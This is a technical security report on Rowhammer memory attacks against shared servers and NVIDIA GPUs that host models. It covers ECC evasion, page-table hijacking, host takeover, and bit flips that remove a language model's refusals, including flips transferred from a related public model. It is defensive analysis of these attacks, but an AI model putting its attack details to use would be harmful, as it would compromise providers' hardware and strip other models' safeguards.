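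Microsoft did not treat Shao and colleagues' findings as a vulnerability because it already had defences against spying between tenants. Those defences may be enough to prevent spying, but they don't necessarily stop one tenant from disturbing another's memory. Google classified the Cloud Run findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team.

Providers can make co-location rarer by changing how they assign work to servers. Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler that first looks for a server where the customer already has a function running, and otherwise picks the one with the fewest different customers. In a simulation with 100 servers and five attackers, this cut the attackers' success rate from 49.5 to 5.6 percent. With 20 attackers it cut the rate from 100 to about 20 percent, and with 50 attackers the rate was still about 31 percent. The effect on performance looked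 small. In the largest test, the share of requests that could use an already running function differed by only 0.39 percent from that of the comparison scheduler.

A provider could use the same idea for virtual machines that host models, though the simulation doesn't show how well it would work there. Fewer strangers would share a server, but an attacker and a victim could still end up on the same one. Dedicated servers prevent that, but in the example that Shao and colleagues priced, the cheapest ones cost $323 a month at Amazon and $444 at Microsoft, compared with $17 and $33 for running the same work as functions.

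### Language models that use main memory

Some language models, especially small ones and those that store their weights as short integers, run entirely on ordinary processors. Their weights stay in main memory for as long as the service runs, as the classifiers' weights did in *DeepHammer*. The older experiments apply most directly to these models.

A model on a GPU can also be exposed, because its weights usually pass through main memory on their way from disk. They may stay there in the file cache or, if the model is idle, as a swapped-out copy. When a model is too large for the GPU, some programs keep part of it in main memory permanently.

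Yan and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter the cached copy of the weights before the victim next loads the model. Error correction on the GPU would not help, because it only protects data after the GPU receives it, and the weights would already be wrong by then.

The longer the weights remain in main memory, the more time an attacker has to move them onto weak cells and flip their bits. Loading a model takes seconds or minutes, which leaves little time for this, but a cached or swapped-out copy can stay in memory for hours. Operators of shared servers can shorten this exposure by turning off swapping and by clearing the cached file after loading, although clearing the file makes the next start slower.

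### Merging, error correction and separate memory regions

Turning off page merging removes the mechanism behind *Flip Feng Shui*, and Razavi and colleagues recommend it where security matters. To find out how much more memory this would require, they examined memory from 1,011 virtual machines built from images that Azure users had shared. The machines needed 506 gigabytes without merging, 271 gigabytes when only pages filled with zeros were merged, and 108 gigabytes with full merging.

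A company that hosts language models would probably lose much less by not merging pages between customers. Most of the memory on its servers holds weights, which are identical only if several tenants run the same unmodified model. That is also when an attacker knows what the victim's pages contain. The company therefore has little reason to merge pages between customers, and it can also avoid sharing weight files by giving each tenant a separate copy.

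Razavi and colleagues also considered keeping page merging but placing each merged page at a random location. They concluded that an attacker could still influence the location by nearly exhausting the host's memory, so the host would have to keep enough memory free. They left determining how much to future work.

ECC memory is standard on servers but usually absent from desktops like those in the two experiments. It would have repaired the single flipped bit in the login key. It would probably also have stopped *DeepHammer*, because Yao and colleagues flipped at most one bit in each page of weights, well within what ECC can repair.

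ECC does not prevent every attack. In 2016, Razavi and colleagues found that their test memory occasionally produced several flips in one 64-bit block, enough to defeat ordinary ECC. Later researchers caused errors in memory that had ECC. To alter a chosen weight this way, an attacker needs a block with several weak cells, which is much rarer than a block with one, and a failed attempt can crash the program or the server.

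ECC can also help the provider detect an attack. While searching for weak cells, the attacker in *DeepHammer* caused about 2.2 flips a second for hours. On a server with ECC, most of these would appear in the log as corrected errors, far more than healthy memory produces. A provider that monitors the log could move other customers off the machine before the attacker finishes the search. Ordinary hardware faults will cause some false alarms.

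Yao and colleagues tested a lower-overhead defense that protects only the bits that would do the most damage if flipped. In each of ten rounds, after they protected one set of bits, the search found another that worked almost as well. They considered it more promising to keep a model's most sensitive layers in the processor's cache, where Rowhammer can't reach them, but the layers of a large language model would rarely fit.

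A hypervisor can instead keep tenants' data in physically separate parts of the same memory chips. Manufacturers divide each memory bank into smaller blocks of rows called subarrays, and hammering a row in one subarray does not disturb rows in another. Siloz, a research hypervisor that Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues presented in 2023, gives each virtual machine its own groups of subarrays, so a tenant can flip bits only in their own memory.

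In the researchers' tests, average performance stayed within about half a percent of an ordinary hypervisor's. The main practical drawback is less flexibility, since the host has to allocate memory in large blocks. This should matter less to a provider of language models than to most providers, because its tenants need large amounts of memory anyway. The hypervisor also needs information about how the chips arrange their rows, which manufacturers don't always disclose.

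Siloz is the most direct defense against an attacker whose virtual machine shares the victim's server, because it still works when the memory has weak cells. It doesn't separate containers within one virtual machine. A provider would also have to keep page merging off, since a page shared by two tenants would undo the separation.

### DDR5's new protections

With DDR5's Refresh Management feature, the processor's memory controller counts row activations in each bank and, after a set number, gives the memory chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. The count covers a whole bank, so the chip still has to identify those rows, and a clever attacker may cause it to pick the wrong ones.

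Per-Row Activation Counting, which the industry added to the DDR5 standard in 2024, removes most of this guesswork by having the chip count the activations of every row. When a count gets too high, the chip signals the memory controller to pause normal work so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. Updating the counts slows memory accesses, and the feature works only if both the memory and the processor support it. A provider therefore can't assume that a server has this protection just because it uses DDR5.

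In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google showed that an attack called Phoenix could reliably flip bits in DDR5 memory. It worked on all 15 modules they tested, all made by SK Hynix between 2021 and 2024. The error correction built into DDR5 chips did not prevent the attack. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped it but added 8.4 percent overhead in their performance tests.

Those modules were in desktop machines, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against a server's additional ECC. Still, a provider shouldn't relax its other precautions because its servers use DDR5. On existing servers, it can keep ECC on and ask its suppliers whether faster refresh is available. When it buys new servers, it can require per-row counting in both the memory and the processor.

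## GPUHammer and GPUThor: how far error correction protects a shared GPU

PrisonBreak's test on a real GPU needed error-correcting code (ECC) to be off, and NVIDIA had already advised customers to turn it on. In August 2026, *GPUThor* showed that turning on ECC is not always enough. On an A6000 with ECC on, its attack caused errors that ECC could not repair and used some of them to take over the machine. How well ECC protects a shared model depends on the card and on whether an error crashes the GPU or goes unnoticed.

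### Eight flips on an A6000

GPU memory is harder to hammer than main memory. Accesses take up to four times as long, the hardware refreshes rows more often, and manufacturers do not document the protections inside the chips. *GPUHammer* made up for the slow accesses by running many of them in parallel. The attacker shared an A6000 with the victim by time-slicing and ran ordinary GPU programs with user-level rights. The researchers found a total of eight bits they could flip in four of the card's memory banks, at least one in each.

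GPUHammer attacked five image classifiers that stored their weights in half precision. Flipping the leading exponent bit of a single weight cut the accuracy of all five to below 1 percent. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 0.1 percent, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

GPUHammer showed that bit flips in a few weak memory cells on a GPU could ruin a model. All eight flips it produced were isolated single-bit errors, which ECC can correct.

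### NVIDIA's first advice, and what ECC costs

The researchers told NVIDIA and the major cloud companies about the attack in January 2025. NVIDIA published a security notice on 9 July, according to a report in The Register reproduced in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). In the notice, NVIDIA pointed out that the A6000 in the experiment had system-level ECC off. An administrator turns on this kind of ECC, unlike the correction built into memory chips. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level ECC for workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta generation to Blackwell.

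According to the same notice, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". That is accurate, but owners still have to work out how exposed their own cards are.

ECC takes up 6.25 percent of memory, which is 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte A6000, enough for 1.5 billion half-precision weights. This loss is fixed, but the slowdown of up to 10 percent depends on the workload, so a provider should measure it on its own models before deciding that ECC's overhead is too high.

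No source surveys how cloud companies set ECC. *GPUThor* reports that ECC was off by default on an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 rented in the cloud, and that the renters had no permission to turn it on. The paper reports that the provider was notified but does not name it, and it describes ECC as off by default on several cloud GPUs. At some companies, a tenant who wants ECC therefore has to ask for it. At others, such as Amazon and Google, customers control the setting, so a tenant may share a card that another customer has configured without ECC.

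### GPUThor's flips with ECC off

*GPUThor* comes from the same University of Toronto group. Earlier GPU attacks used many of their memory accesses as decoys to divert the memory's built-in protection. *GPUThor* directs more of the accesses at the rows next to the target, which raises the intensity of the hammering 6.6-fold, and still evades the protection.

The researchers tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With ECC off, they tested four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. They also ran *GPUHammer*'s older method on the same cards for comparison. The last two columns count the 16-byte blocks in which two or three bits flipped.

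| Card | Flips, older method | Flips, *GPUThor* | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 | 0 |

These results equal about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The strongest comparable attack on DDR4 main memory reached 550,000, so GPU memory has lost most of its apparent advantage. The older method found only about 20 flips on each of three of the four cards, so it would have greatly understated their vulnerability.

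The blocks with more than one flip matter most because they show the errors ECC would have to handle if it were on. Of these, 387 had two flips and two had three. These counts come from tests with ECC off, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) presents them as results with ECC on. The researchers tested ECC separately, on one card.

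### Why three wrong bits can look like one

A small version of a standard error-correcting code shows how a repair can go wrong. It protects eight data bits with five check bits. The first twelve positions are numbered 1 to 12, with check bits at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 and data bits in the rest.

Every position number is a sum of some of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the checks with those numbers cover that position. Position 10, for example, is 8 + 2, so checks 8 and 2 cover it. When the hardware stores the data, it sets each check bit so that the positions that bit covers contain an even number of ones. A thirteenth bit does the same for the whole block.

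If one bit flips, every check that covers it fails, and the numbers of the failed checks add up to the bit's position, so the hardware can flip it back. But if two flipped bits fall under the same check, the number of ones it covers is even again and the check passes.

| Bits that flip | Position checks that fail | Whole-block check | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 8, which add up to 10 | Fails | Repairs bit 10 correctly |
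| 3 and 10 | 1 and 8, which add up to 9 | Passes | Reports an error it cannot repair |
| 3, 5 and 10 | 4 and 8, which add up to 12 | Fails | Flips bit 12, which was correct |

The hardware can detect two flips because some position checks fail while the whole-block check passes, which a single flip cannot cause. Three flips produce the same pattern of failed checks as one flip at position 12. The hardware therefore flips the bit at position 12, which leaves four wrong bits in a block that passes every check.

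NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. The researchers infer from the A6000's behavior that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data, which is enough to hold eight half-precision weights. The triple error they found with ECC on behaved as in the example. The card recorded it as a corrected error, and a fourth bit flipped at a position that depended only on the other three.

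### Crashes and silent errors with ECC on

The A6000 belonged to the researchers, so they could turn ECC on. *GPUThor* then caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent faulty repair in four of the card's banks. The test with ECC off had found only 53 blocks with two flips on this card and none with three, so a single round of testing can miss many of the blocks with multiple flips.

An uncorrectable error on any of these four cards stops every program on the GPU, including other tenants' programs, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. On the A6000 this happened about once an hour, although CyberInsider (2026) reports a reset every two hours. The researchers estimate that an A5000 would crash about every 20 minutes.

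If each recovery took 0.3 hours, a figure from a study of large GPU installations, the A6000 would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. That assumes the attacker gets back onto the card after every reset. A provider can prevent this by refusing to put a tenant back on a shared GPU after repeated crashes.

The crashes also use up spare memory. After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the affected row at the next reset with one of the bank's eight spares. On the A6000, the ninth uncorrectable error in one bank came within 18 hours, and the card then showed a flag that makes it eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The researchers note that dishonest owners could use the attack to get a new card for free. A provider should take a flagged card out of shared use and not just reset it, because the affected bank has no spares left and its weak cells will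 keep producing the same errors.

A crash takes a hosted model offline, but it also removes any altered weights, because the service has to reload the model from its file. The driver can take up to 10 milliseconds to stop the programs, and until then they can read the corrupted data. That is too short to change more than a little of a model's output, though it was long enough for the takeover.

A faulty repair is much rarer but more dangerous for the model, because nothing crashes and the wrong weights stay in use until the next reload. Only one place where this can happen was found in the four banks, which make up about half a gigabyte of the card's 48. At that rate, the whole card might contain around a hundred, but a single find is very weak evidence for that estimate. Searching the entire card one bank at a time, at a day per bank, would take more than a year.

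An attacker might not need to search all of it, since PrisonBreak altered language models using only two physical locations. But each of those locations let the attacker change one bit, while a triple error changes four bits in a block of eight weights and occurs only if all three weak cells hold values that can flip. These limits would make it considerably harder to find a set of changes that removes a model's refusals and leaves the rest intact, and *GPUThor* did not attempt this.

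### The takeover with ECC on

*GPUThor* reports administrator access to the host with ECC on, but only on the A6000. The researchers could not enable ECC on the three rented cards. Two news accounts contradict the paper. Kaspersky writes that the researchers could not demonstrate running code of their choice with ECC on, while The Next Web reports administrator access with ECC on for all four cards.

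The attack began with an ordinary user's program that had the card to itself. The test therefore shows a user taking over the machine, but it does not include a second tenant on a time-sliced GPU. Preparation took four days and the final stage took under two minutes. The Next Web gives a figure of 1.1 minutes for the whole attack, but that applies with ECC off. With the older method, the same attack took almost 22 hours.

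The result also depended on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can access. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 could be used for a takeover, but only with the IOMMU off. The silent faulty repair gave control of the host even with the IOMMU on. A provider that turns on both protections therefore blocks the more common route but remains exposed to the rare one.

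If someone with control of the host then overwrote a model's weights, ECC would not detect the change, because an ordinary write also updates the check bits. On the affected cards, this indirect route is a more realistic threat to a model than a triple error that happens to occur in the right weights.

### GDDR6X, HBM, GDDR7 and the A100

*GPUThor* also tried its method on other rented cards, testing one gigabyte of memory on each, and found no bit flips. The next table combines these tests with those in *GPUHammer* and with Sims's report, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that a different group of researchers found the RTX 3060 vulnerable too.

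| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | A10, L4, L40, laptop RTX 3080, Ada-generation workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM | None | A30; A100 (*GPUHammer*'s method only) |
| GDDR7 | No test | No test |

Neither memory type nor chip generation alone explains which cards had bit flips. GDDR6 cards appear both among those with flips and among those without. *GPUThor*'s main text describes flips on all the Ampere cards with GDDR6 that it tested, but its appendix lists the A10 and the laptop RTX 3080, which belong to the same chip families, among the cards without flips. The researchers suggest that these cards may have different built-in protections, which a more sophisticated attack might bypass.

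The maker of the memory chips may also matter. The researchers confirmed that their A6000 has Samsung memory, but they could not identify the maker on the other three vulnerable cards, which were in cloud machines. Comparing chips is expensive because manufacturers solder the memory to the card, so researchers have to buy or rent entire GPUs.

A GPU that shows no flips in testing may still be vulnerable. The A6000 seemed nearly immune in 2025, with eight flips in four banks, but a year later the same GPU model produced tens of thousands.

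*GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, a server GPU with HBM, and *GPUThor* did not test one. The Next Web nevertheless passes on a report that a takeover can still work on the A100. *GPUThor* argues that the A100 uses the same class of ECC, which would also miss a triple error if an attacker could cause one. That inference about the error-correcting code is reasonable, but it is not evidence that an attacker can flip three nearby bits in an A100's memory, or even one.

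When ECC detects an error, the A100 and later server cards can confine the damage to the program that used the faulty memory, so other tenants' programs can keep running. This makes crashing the card less useful to an attacker. It doesn't help with silent errors, because the hardware does not recognise them as failures.

The Next Web also says the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the paper's list of tested cards includes none with that memory. *GPUHammer* notes that the RTX 5090, which uses GDDR7, and the H100, which uses a newer form of HBM, have error correction inside the memory chips. This probably hides single flips, which makes these cards safer against simple attacks but harder to assess, because a tester may see no flips even where weak cells exist.

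### Where ECC is still enough

ECC remains a reasonable main protection for GPUs that run only the provider's own trusted programs, because the errors there come mostly from ordinary hardware faults, which rarely put three errors in one block. The Next Web points out that a GPU with a single customer is still exposed if it runs untrusted code, such as a package that a training script downloads.

Among GPUs that strangers share, the case for relying on ECC is strongest for server models with HBM. No bits flipped on these cards in the tests, and the newer models can stop detected errors from spreading. The evidence for the L4, the L40 and the Ada workstation cards is similar, but it comes from testing only one gigabyte of memory per card with a method developed on older hardware. A provider can rely on ECC for all of these cards for now if it follows new research and can move tenants to separate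 cards at short notice.

On the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, ECC is not enough protection between tenants who do not trust each other. It should still be on, because it corrects the great majority of flips and makes an attack take days instead of minutes. The provider should also give each tenant a separate card, and the IOMMU must be on to protect the host from that tenant.

A provider with RTX 3060s should treat them as vulnerable too. With cards that have shown no bit flips but cannot run ECC, the provider would depend entirely on the memory's built-in protection, which did not prevent flips on the four workstation cards.

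### NVIDIA's notice of August 2026

NVIDIA updated its guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. In OSG's (2026) summary, NVIDIA recommends enabling ECC on every card that supports it and checking that the IOMMU is restricting the GPU's access to main memory. It also recommends using data-centre products where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs.

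In 2025 the main advice was to use ECC, but OSG now warns its members not to treat it as complete protection. NVIDIA's notice lists the same four workstation cards as vulnerable and, as CyberInsider reports, says that the tested GDDR6X and HBM2e devices showed no bit flips under the same attack.

A new driver cannot fully fix a weakness in the memory chips. *GPUThor* recommends stronger error correction, which would use more memory and reduce speed, or hardware protections such as Refresh Management and Per-Row Activation Counting. Providers will have to wait for new products to get either. The problem also has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, so a provider whose security scanner relies on it has to look for the affected cards itself.

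The researchers are due to present *GPUThor* at the ACM CCS conference in The Hague, which runs from 15 to 19 November 2026. The Next Web reports that they plan to release the attack code on 15 November. Until then, anyone who wants to use the attack has to reconstruct it from the paper, which takes considerable skill. Providers with affected cards should aim to stop sharing them among strangers by that date.

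### What error counts can reveal

An operator has error counts to watch only when ECC is on. The card then counts corrected errors, and the driver reports uncorrectable errors and row replacements. As with main memory, a jump in corrected errors can warn the provider while the attacker is still searching for weak cells.

The signal should be strong on a vulnerable card. With ECC off, *GPUThor* found about 1,500 flips an hour on the A6000 under the best conditions. If ECC corrected errors at a similar rate, the count of corrected errors would be noticeably high within minutes.

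But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. At 1,500 errors an hour, that could happen within a few hours. A provider that reads the total once a day might see a high number that no longer changes and conclude that the errors have stopped. It is better to read the counter every few minutes, store the readings elsewhere and raise an alarm when the count rises quickly.

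Uncorrectable errors are easier to notice because the GPU crashes, and the driver logs where in memory each one occurred. But an operator who investigated only crashes could have missed the researchers' four-day preparation for the takeover, which was designed to avoid uncorrectable errors. Corrected errors would have been the available warning during those days.

The card records a faulty repair as a corrected error, so it produces no warning of its own and cannot be distinguished in the count from the thousands of successful repairs around it. It does not trigger a row replacement either. After a sudden rise in corrected errors, a provider therefore cannot assume that ECC has kept the weights intact, and should reload every model on the card from a clean copy.

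The counts also don't identify the attacker. The card does not log where it corrected an error, and a failing memory chip can raise the count too. On a time-sliced GPU, the provider could compare when the count rose with when each tenant's programs were running. If the errors stop when one tenant leaves and reappear on that tenant's next card, a hardware fault is an unlikely cause.

Ordinary users can read the count of corrected errors, so an attacker can use it to learn whether the hammering is working. Hiding the count from tenants would not be enough, because the researchers could also detect corrections from how long their own programs took to run.

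*GPUThor* leaves a detailed study of monitoring to future work and gives no threshold for an alarm, so a provider has to set one from its own cards' normal error rates. When a card exceeds that threshold, the safest response is to move the other tenants to different hardware before looking for the cause.

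## GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge: from ordinary user to control of the machine

Three research teams showed in 2026 that, on some NVIDIA cards, a program with ordinary privileges can use Rowhammer to take control of the GPU's memory and then reach the server's main memory. Most papers on bit-flip attacks also give the attacker ordinary privileges, but they assume that the host stays secure, which is an unsafe assumption on these cards.

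The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer wrote *GPUBreach*. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) independently reached similar results. All three attacks corrupt the GPU's page tables, and *GPUThor* later did the same with ECC on.

### What a page table does

Each program on a GPU uses its own set of memory addresses, called virtual addresses. The GPU translates them into physical locations using a page table, which the driver (NVIDIA's software for managing the card) sets up for that program. A program normally can't reach another tenant's data because its page table has no entry that points to it. An attacker who gains control of their own program's page table can point its entries at any part of the GPU's memory, including other tenants' data.

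The GPU keeps these tables in the same memory chips as users' data, so Rowhammer can alter them. Each of the three attacks needed only one bit flip in a suitable place. Unlike PrisonBreak, they don't require the attacker to move the victim's weights, so removing the shared memory pool and turning off swapping doesn't block them.

The slowest part is finding a usable bit flip. The *GPUBreach* researchers searched six memory banks for about 21 hours and found 34 flips, nine of them suitable. With one of those, they gained control of the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* gives 20 seconds for the entire compromise, but that figure excludes the search.

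### The three attacks compared

| Attack | Card | ECC | IOMMU | Access finally gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | All GPU memory, and root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off, by a co-author's account | All GPU memory and all main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 | Evidently off or absent | Off | All GPU memory and all main memory, and root on the host |

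Wan and colleagues' presentation of GeForge does not mention ECC. Their attack works with a single flip, however, which ECC would have repaired.

Press accounts disagree about whether GDDRHammer works with the IOMMU on. The Hacker News (2026) mentions the need to turn it off only for GeForge, so a reader could conclude that GDDRHammer works with it on. Goodin (2026), in *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs*, says both attacks require the IOMMU to be off. He also quotes *GDDRHammer* co-author Andrew Kwong, who confirms that an IOMMU can prevent the GPU from accessing sensitive parts of main memory.

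Accounts also differ on whether GDDRHammer gives the attacker administrator rights (root). The German news site heise, in its report on *GPUBreach*, writes that GDDRHammer does not. That is true of the experiment, in which the attacker's program read and overwrote a secret that another program held in main memory. The victim program revealed the secret's address, which a real attacker would have to find. But someone who can rewrite all of main memory can also give themselves root, so for a provider the difference between the two is small. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the two teams' joint page, lists a root shell among the consequences.

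Hu and colleagues also tested more cards than anyone before them. They examined 25 GPUs from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations and found bit flips on nearly all the A6000s, so the single A6000 on which Coalson and colleagues altered models was probably not unusually prone to flips. On the card that Hu and colleagues attacked, using the flips to reach main memory took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials.

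### Why the IOMMU did not stop GPUBreach

A GPU can read and write main memory directly, which speeds up transfers. The IOMMU can't block this access entirely, because the GPU and its driver exchange messages through a small region of main memory. GPUBreach alters those messages. The driver runs with the operating system's privileges and treats what it receives from the GPU as valid, so an altered message can make it overwrite protected memory.

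The researchers found this weakness in a range of driver versions, up to the 580.95.05 release on their test machine. They also confirmed the host stage of the attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but they had to simulate the bit flips because neither card produced any. They assumed that the attacker can learn where the operating system keeps certain data. Earlier research had shown ways to learn this, but a real attacker would have to complete this extra step.

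NVIDIA could close this route by making the driver check every message from the GPU. But the attacker would still control the GPU's own memory, which the IOMMU doesn't protect in any of the three attacks, so model weights on the card are exposed whether the IOMMU is on or off.

Providers should still turn on the IOMMU, because it keeps GDDRHammer and GeForge out of main memory. According to Goodin, it is off by default in a computer's start-up settings, for compatibility and speed. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that the IOMMU alone is not enough but then advises users to rely solely on it, evidently because a "not" was left out.

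### Which tenants could reach which models

*GPUBreach* focuses on GPUs attached directly to the host, including those that containers share. An attacker who gains root on such a host controls every container on the server, so giving each tenant a separate card is not enough to protect tenants from one another. On a server with eight vulnerable cards, a tenant with one card could take over the host and reach the models on the other seven.

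The result should be less serious when a provider assigns a whole card to one virtual machine, because the driver then runs inside that machine, where the tenant is normally already the administrator. The IOMMU still has to confine the card to that machine's memory, and *GPUBreach* did not test this setup.

The attack also needs unified virtual memory, a feature that lets programs treat GPU memory and main memory as one space. It therefore doesn't work where NVIDIA's software disables the feature, for example when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card. A provider could turn the feature off elsewhere, but programs that depend on it would stop working. The researchers list the attack's effect as unknown under hardware partitioning and under confidential computing, which encrypts tenants' data to protect it from the host.

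### What this access means for a model's weights

In a direct bit-flip attack, the attacker can change only a few weights and usually has to know them beforehand. Neither limit applies to someone who can read and write all of the GPU's memory.

*GPUBreach* shows that an attacker can read a language model's weights from GPU memory while a server is using the model. Keeping a model private, or fine-tuning a public one, therefore doesn't keep its weights from such an attacker. They could copy the weights, search the copy for useful changes on their own hardware, and return to make those changes. Reading the A6000's entire 48 gigabytes takes a little over ten seconds at best. Sending a large model's weights out of the data centre would take longer, and a provider that monitors network traffic might notice.

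The researchers could write anywhere in the memory that held a language model, though they did not rewrite one. With this access, the number of weak memory cells would no longer limit how many weights an attacker could change. The attacker could remove refusals by editing billions of weights, as in the method that Coalson and colleagues compared with PrisonBreak, and the victim would be less likely to notice. The attacker could also replace the whole model with another of the same size and structure.

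An attacker who can write to memory also avoids several obstacles to direct bit flips. Storing weights as 8-bit integers no longer helps the defender, because the attacker can choose any value. A defence that raises the number of flips an attack needs from 20 to 200 does not help against someone who can overwrite an entire layer.

The attacker may not need to alter the weights. In another experiment, *GPUBreach* changed one instruction in the GPU's copy of an NVIDIA library that performs matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80 percent to about 0.1 percent, while their running time changed by less than 7 percent. A check of the weights would not have detected the change. The experiment did not include any language models, although the heise report describes the classifiers as such. Removing a language model's refusals this way would be harder, because the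 change would have to leave its other abilities intact.

### Checks that run on the compromised machine

If the attacker controls only the GPU's memory, the provider can still use a program on the main processor to compare the weights with a clean copy. A check that runs on the GPU is less reliable, because its code and the expected result are in memory that the attacker can edit.

An attacker with root on the host controls both kinds of check and can alter the checking program, the stored checksums (short codes computed from the correct weights), the error logs and the weight file on disk. Reloading the model from that file could bring back the altered version. Having another machine request the checksum doesn't help either, because the compromised host can return the correct number while it runs a different model.

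A provider therefore needs to keep clean weights and logs on a separate machine that the host can't alter. If the provider suspects a takeover, it should rebuild the host before loading the model again, because an attacker who still controls the host can change the new copy too.

When GPUBreach takes over the host, the GPU stops working properly and needs a reset, which interrupts any model running on it. An operator who treats this as an ordinary crash and restarts the service would miss a visible sign of the attack. The reset is needed only after the attack on the driver, so an attacker who just wants the model can stop after attacking the GPU's memory and avoid the reset.

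### How NVIDIA and the cloud companies responded

The *GPUBreach* researchers reported their attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and then to Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice from July 2025. When Goodin asked the company about the three attacks in April 2026, a representative referred him to that notice, which predated all of them. NVIDIA advised Hu and colleagues to make sure that ECC was on. It updated the notice in August 2026, more than nine months after the first report.

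Turning on ECC was reasonable advice against the three attacks as demonstrated, since all of them depended on flips that ECC could correct. The advice was less useful to tenants who could not change that setting. *GPUBreach* also proposed changes that only NVIDIA can make, such as having the driver store page tables away from users' data.

Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty for reporting the security flaw. BleepingComputer reports no response from AWS or Microsoft, but they may have changed their systems without announcing it, as cloud companies often do.

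The heise report compares the $600 with the $43,000 that Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, and concludes that Google does not consider the danger particularly high. That may be true of Google's own services, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because GPUBreach exploits Samsung memory chips and an NVIDIA driver rather than a Google product such as Chrome. Bounties also depend on each programme's rules. NVIDIA's programme pays between $150 and $15,000, depending on a flaw's severity and which of three tiers it falls into.

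The *GPUBreach* paper gives the amount of Google's award but not the reasons for it. The low sum could mean that Google rents out few affected cards, that it already separates tenants in a way that blocks the attack, or that its rules set low rewards for flaws in other companies' products. None of these explanations would mean that the risk is low for a smaller provider that lets strangers share A6000s through containers.

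Goodin wrote in April 2026 that nobody had ever found Rowhammer used in a real attack. That is better evidence of low immediate risk than the bounty is, although a successful attack might go unnoticed. Since then, the *GPUBreach* researchers have published their code, which reduces the skill an attacker needs. An attacker still needs a vulnerable card, hours to search it and a target worth the effort, all of which are available at a provider that hosts valuable models on shared workstation cards.

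## Invisible Hands and transferred attacks: what the attacker must know

An attacker who takes over a GPU can read a hosted model's weights, but one who can only flip bits must choose the bits beforehand. In most attacks, the attacker chooses them by searching a copy of the victim's model, so keeping the weights secret should give some protection. How much depends on whether the tenant hosts a public model, a private fine-tune of one, or a private model trained from scratch.

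Secrecy offers almost no protection for a public model. Anyone can download the weights, so the only secret left is which model the service runs. Many services advertise that, and the attacker in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* can work it out from a few queries.

### Private fine-tunes

An attacker who can't see a tenant's privately fine-tuned model can search a related public model for bits to flip, then flip the bits at the same positions in the private one. Coalson and colleagues tried this on four pairs of models, editing the weights directly instead of hammering memory. They call the setting black-box, but the attacker must know which public model is related to the victim's, so it is grey-box by the usual definitions.

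The table gives the share of harmful test requests that each victim answered before the attack, after flips found on the related model, and after flips found on the victim itself. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

| Model searched | Victim | What they share | Before | Transferred flips | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
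| Tulu3-8B before its last training stage | Tulu3-8B | All training except the last stage | 8.2% | 70.4% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama2-7B | Architecture and pre-training | 1.3% | 49.1% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Architecture only | 18.2% | 19.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2-7B | Training stages, but not architecture | 13.8% | 16.4% | 93.1% |

In the last two pairs, the attack achieved almost nothing. With 159 test requests, the increases amount to two and four more harmful answers.

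The pattern arises because fine-tuning starts from the public model's weights and usually moves each one only slightly, so a weight keeps roughly its old value and role. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from -0.109 to -0.107. Flipping the leading exponent bit turns the old value into about -7,140 and the new one into about -7,010. An attacker who doesn't know the exact weight therefore gets nearly the same result.

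Two models that were pre-trained separately have no such connection. Vicuna v1.3 and v1.5 have the same layout, but weights at the same position serve different functions in the two models. The two Qwen2 models differ in size, so even their layouts don't match.

Four pairs are too few to show how steeply success falls as models diverge. The result for Llama2-7B may also understate how well flips transfer. The direct attack on Vicuna-7B v1.5 used 12 flips and the one on Llama2-7B used 25, so part of the gap between 49 and 87 percent may come from making fewer flips.

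The case of a tenant who lightly fine-tunes a public chat model is probably closest to the Tulu3 pair, where the attack kept about four fifths of its success. The tenant would also get little warning, because the transferred flips left Tulu3-8B's average accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama2-7B's by less than two points.

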